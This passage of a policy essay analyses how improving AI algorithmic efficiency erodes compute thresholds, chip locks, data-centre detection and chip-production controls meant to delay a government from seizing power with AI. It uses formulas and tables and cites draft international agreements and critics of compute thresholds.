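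The same reasoning can set a limit on chip supply. Rearranging the central formula gives the largest supply that keeps the gathering time at t months:

chips per month = chips needed today / (t × g^(t/12))

For the target of 125,000 chips, with no starting stock, the limits are as follows.

| Gathering time wanted | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6,900 a month | 3,500 a month | 1,000 a month |
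| 2 years | 2,300 a month | 580 a month | 52 a month |
| 3 years | 1,000 a month | 130 a month | 3 a month |

At g = 3, extending the delay from one year to two requires cutting supply by a factor of six. At g = 10, it requires cutting supply by a factor of 20, and a three-year delay would require stopping almost every chip.

These figures also support the proposal's safety margin. Suppose governments assume g = 3 and limit the state to 580 chips a month, expecting a two-year delay. If the true rate is 10, the state gathers enough chips in 14 months. If it is 30, the state needs less than 11 months, which is below the one-year minimum despite the two-year target.

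The limits would have to tighten over time. To maintain a two-year delay at g = 3, the permitted supply would have to fall from 580 chips a month today to about 190 for a seizure in one year and 64 for a seizure in two years. Any existing stock of chips makes the delay harder to maintain. At g = 3, a state with more than about 14,000 unlocked chips would need less than two years to rebuild even if it obtained no more. A three-year delay would require a stock of no more than about 4,600.

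The September proposal allows for such changes. If someone published a more efficient method or released a powerful open-weight model, the authority in charge of the pause could lower the maximum number of chips or order developers to destroy their most capable models. As an example, the proposal suggests that a pause which permits GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one which permits the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. Both adjustments require people to give up chips or models they already have, and a government preparing to seize power would have strong reason to hide its chips and keep a copy of the model.

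## Judging how long hardware safeguards hold

Hardware safeguards weaken at different speeds as compute requirements fall. A ban on training runs above a fixed size stops working once a dangerous model can be trained with less compute than the limit. A chip lock still works as well as before, but the state needs fewer unlocked chips. Inspectors may still find every large data centre after a small one has become sufficient. The earlier example of a capability that needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today gives a rough date for each of these changes.

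### Fixed compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute or chip capacity above which rules apply. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since the requirement after y years is C₀ / gʸ, a model that is above a threshold today will fit beneath it after:

years = ln(C₀ / threshold) / ln(g)

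| Threshold (FLOP) | Years at g = 2 | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10²⁵ | 5.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 9.0 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 10²² | 15.6 | 9.8 | 4.7 |

The table includes a rate of 2 because runs below a low threshold are small, and some efficiency gains are smaller in small runs.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses the two lowest thresholds. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code and data, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve. Smaller runs need no approval. The upper limit is a little below the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with that much compute to be harmless with mid-2025 algorithms, and they wanted to leave some room for better algorithms. A run at the lower limit takes 16 H100s about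 a week, so hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

At g = 3, the example capability would fall outside the ban after 5.7 years and outside all supervision after 9.8 years. At g = 10, these times fall to 2.7 and 4.7 years. The ban would already allow some fairly capable models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored higher than a model trained with about 11 times as much compute.

Some other proposals would let a developer carry out the example run today with a licence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in four draft agreements, and two of them ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which is twice the size of the example run.

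Any such limit matters before a government seizes power, because it determines which training runs other parties can see. After the seizure, the government would ignore it. Once training the model takes less than 10²² FLOP, a ministry could do it before the seizure without telling anyone. If the government then lost its locked chips, it would already have the trained model and would need only enough hardware to run it.

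Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. They counted 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, many of them open-weight, and nobody can stop people from using those. This limit may erode soonest. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1, which is at most about 2 × 10²³ FLOP at the earlier conversion rate. A twofold efficiency gain would bring the same step within the limit.

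Thresholds on training compute can also miss gains from longer reasoning. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model trained below a threshold might match one above it by spending more compute on each answer. This has limits, since a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times as much inference. But a threshold that also counted inference would depend on how people use a model, which is much harder to check than how a developer trained it.

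### Locks on individual chips

A lock that stops a chip works regardless of what the chip is running, so better algorithms do not weaken it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that controls on individual chips hold up well as compute requirements fall, although enforcement costs rise because more actors become able to break the rules.

This applies only to locks that stop the chip completely. Ansari describes a licensing scheme in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. A state with a million such H100s would keep the equivalent of 10,000 working ones. At g = 3, the compute requirement falls 100-fold in 4.2 years, and by then the slowed chips could do what all million can do today at full speed. A lock that allows small workloads and blocks large ones has the same weakness, because it relies on a compute threshold. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 paper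 on governing inference, argues that systems that identify dangerous inference by its compute use also have this problem, because as algorithms improve, the same work uses less compute and falls below the detection threshold.

The time needed to install locks is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, followed by 4 years until locked chips are widespread. In those 5.5 to 8 years, at g = 3, the example's compute requirement would fall by a factor of 420 to 6,600. A four-month training run would then take about 300 H100s after 5.5 years, or about 20 after 8. Even at g = 2, it would take only about 2,800 or 490. Locks developed from now on would therefore come too late for this capability, but they could still delay a state that wanted one requiring much more compute.

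Chips without locks, including chips made before the locks, weaker AI chips and consumer graphics chips, also become more important as fewer of them are needed. If an unlocked chip is a tenth as strong as an H100, a state would need 1.25 million of them today for the four-month run. After three years, it would need 46,000 at g = 3 or 1,250 at g = 10, plus more to make up for slow links. Slow links may also become less of an obstacle. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over the internet, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

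One remedy is to extend the rules to more kinds of chip. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers any connected group of chips with more combined capacity than 16 H100s, including hardware that was not designed for AI but works well for it. A group of 200 chips, each a tenth as strong as an H100, would count. Owners would have to declare these groups and accept monitoring, which is easier to apply to old chips than a built-in lock.

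Extending the rules to home computers would be a much larger step. Sastry and colleagues propose limiting compute governance to AI chips, partly to reduce its effect on consumers and individuals. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. The objection is especially strong when the aim is to prevent a seizure of power, because a repressive government would find a system for inspecting or disabling private computers very useful. It seems better to accept that locks cannot protect against capabilities that run on consumer hardware.

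### Finding unlocked sites

Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point." They looked for this point in three tasks: controlling known chips, keeping new chips from escaping control, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

Satellite images reveal large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which is unusual for buildings of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this method reliable only above about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents draw. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

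The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre in the sample above that size and missed all four below it. Four cases are too few to establish where detection fails. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody has tried to hide the site. If someone has, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues give a similar range: they expect sites with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

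A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents performs about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in four months. The next table shows when sites of different sizes could train the example model in four months.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | FLOP in four months | Years until sufficient, g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
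| 100 | 4 × 10²³ | 10.3 | 6.5 | 3.1 |

At g = 3, inspectors could therefore no longer rely on satellites to find a sufficient site after 2.3 years. If better methods made sites with 1,000 chips equally easy to find, inspectors would gain another 2.1 years at g = 3, but only one year at g = 10. A state could also start sooner by training for longer. A one-year run performs three times as much computation as a four-month run, so at g = 3 the state could begin a year earlier, though it would finish only about four months earlier.

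Detection gives even less protection against a state that already has a trained model. Eight B300s can run Kimi K3, and no satellite will find them. Whether satellites would detect the hardware needed to read the messages of 50 million people depends on how fast the chips process them. At the measured rate, the task takes 950 B300s, roughly 2,000 H100-equivalents or somewhat more, which could escape notice. If the rate were a tenth of that, it would take more than 20,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites should detect.

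Finding a site does not stop it from running, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response to others. Finding undeclared chips before a seizure could lead to an inspection or a demand to put them under shared control. If the chips are found after a seizure, other governments mainly learn how much time they have to impose sanctions or take stronger action.

### Controlling chip production

Control of chip production should weaken last, because making advanced chips takes far more equipment than using them. TSMC dominates fabrication, only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Tracking every chip in this way does not depend on how many chips a training run needs.

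Algorithmic efficiency gains reduce the number of missing chips inspectors can tolerate. The state in the example would need 125,000 H100s today, or about 0.6% of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI had counted by the time of the paper. After three years at g = 3, it would need about 4,600, or 0.02% of that total. A tracking system that lost one chip in a thousand would be good enough today but not after those three years.

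Secret chip factories could eventually become a problem too. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them infeasible for frontier AI chips today because the manufacturing process is too complex. As compute requirements fall, a state could manage with fewer and simpler chips, which a smaller factory could make. Even then, the factory should be easier to find than the data centre that used its chips, so the search for data centres would fail first.

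This reasoning is less reassuring about a country that already makes its own AI chips, since its government could seize the factories and build chips without locks. The draft agreement would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor, but a government that had just seized power would be unlikely to comply. Other countries could still withhold equipment and memory. Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry. Controls that slow a state now may therefore give it more independent factories several years later.

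### Lowering the limits on a schedule

Lowering the threshold every year would make the ban last longer. If the threshold started at 10²⁴ FLOP and were divided by three each year, the compute needed to train the example model would never fall below it at g = 3. At g = 10, the compute needed would still fall below the threshold, but after 5.2 years instead of 2.7.

After 4.2 years, the ban's threshold would fall to 10²² FLOP, below which the draft agreement currently requires no approval. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million in rented chips. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 10²⁴ would cost $700,000 and one of 10²² only $7,000. A limit that at first restricted large companies would therefore extend to university groups and small businesses within about four years. Ansari cites a warning that lowering thresholds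 to stop attacks with small AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and commercial uses.

The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip after 2.5 years at g = 3, or after 1.2 years at g = 10.

Regulators also face pressure to raise thresholds, because developers use more compute every year and a fixed threshold covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but at g = 3 the compute needed for any given capability would fall below the threshold 2.1 years sooner.

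The draft agreement sets no fixed schedule for lowering its limits. The head of its technical body could lower a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Inspectors would also test models trained with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP to see how capable small models were becoming. This is better than relying on a guess about g made years in advance, but it still requires two rival governments to agree repeatedly to restrict themselves further.

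### Whether compute is a good measure of risk

Some critics think that no adjustment to compute thresholds would be enough. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. Small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, has 4.5% of BLOOM 176B's parameters but easily outperforms it. Better data and longer reasoning also add capabilities that training FLOP may not reflect. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and the US and EU policies include no justification for their thresholds of 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

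The comparisons of model size are weaker evidence than they seem, because a small model trained on a lot of text can take as much compute as a large model trained on little. But the comparisons of training compute in earlier sections support the same conclusion, and V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B with about a thirteenth of the compute.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a "very crude proxy for risk", but defend it because a developer can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can check it without seeing the model or its data. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, since a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. They want thresholds to serve as a first filter. Models above the threshold would undergo tests of what they can do, and the results would determine which safety measures apply. Most developers would not have to run these tests.

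Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear there first. This is a good reason to watch the largest training runs, but watching them does not help with known capabilities, which small developers will reach later with runs below the compute threshold.

Hooker's remedy has a similar weakness. It combines a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year with an index of several risk measures. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker then led, also recommends thresholds that change over time. A percentile keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but if it is a percentile of training compute, the threshold will rise as developers build larger models.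 Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold per year. If the threshold rose at that pace while the compute required for a known capability fell threefold, the ratio between them would grow 15-fold each year. Regulators would then have to rely on the risk index to identify dangerous small models.

Capability tests could do this in principle, because they measure the danger more directly. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer limits based on capability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, its weights exist and someone may have copied them. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities, so their scores are hard to translate into a level of risk. Testing every small model would also be expensive. A cheaper option is to test a sample of small models each year and use the results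 to correct C₀ and the thresholds.

Hooker's critique applies less directly to locks than to compute thresholds, which identify risky models well only if compute is a good measure of risk. A keyholder can withhold a licence effectively as long as the state lacks enough other chips. Hooker's evidence that small models are improving quickly still matters, because it means the state needs fewer chips. But the alternatives Hooker proposes require a developer's cooperation, and a government that has seized power would not submit its models for testing, so physical control of chips remains useful against it even if compute thresholds are a poor way to regulate companies.

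### Tracking chips early

Barnett accepts that compute limits erode and concludes that governments should act soon, because some changes would be hard to undo later. Barnett rates algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips as difficult. But governments could recover from a failure of chip monitoring by switching to stricter methods. Nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips are too many or which model will be dangerous, so governments may notice either problem only after it has happened.

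Barnett recommends measures that are much less restrictive than a halt to AI development. Governments would locate existing chips, act against smuggling and require new chips to work only if their location is verified. They would also keep the supply chain concentrated, fund research on chip monitoring and require developers to report new capabilities. Small buyers would rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. Barnett expects these steps to cost relatively little today.

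An argument from unknown points of no return could justify acting early at any date, so by itself it gives little indication of how urgent action is. The falling compute requirement gives a more concrete reason not to delay. At g = 3, the number of chips a state needs for the example capability falls by two thirds each year. Inspectors who start later have to find smaller stocks of chips among a larger total.

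They would already have some information to start from. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had used public information to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. However, Epoch AI had found the data centres that house only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large data centres.

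Early tracking could also bring locks into use sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate that chip security good enough for an agreement between rival states is two to five years away. If inspectors already knew where existing chips were, they could then retrofit them in one to two years instead of waiting for new chips to replace them. The total would be three to seven years, compared with the 5.5 to 8 that Ansari cites. After three years at g = 3, the example model would still need about 4,600 H100s for four months, compared with 300 after 5.5 years.

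Hooker's objections are reasons for some caution. Policies are hard to change once they exist, and governments have few technical staff, whom they may need for harms that AI already causes. These objections apply less to a chip register than to a compute threshold, because a register does not require anyone to decide which models are dangerous. But Ansari notes that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse such registers. A government planning to seize power could use one to find every privately owned chip without a lock and add it to its starting stock. Concentrating chips in a few large data centres would also make them easier to seize.

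The order in which the measures are introduced therefore matters. If a single government holds the register and the chips have no locks, tracking could shorten the rebuild time it was meant to extend. If several countries shared the register, the others could at least see how large a stock that government could seize. They could then insist on locks for the largest data centres first, where each installation would put the most chips beyond that government's reach.
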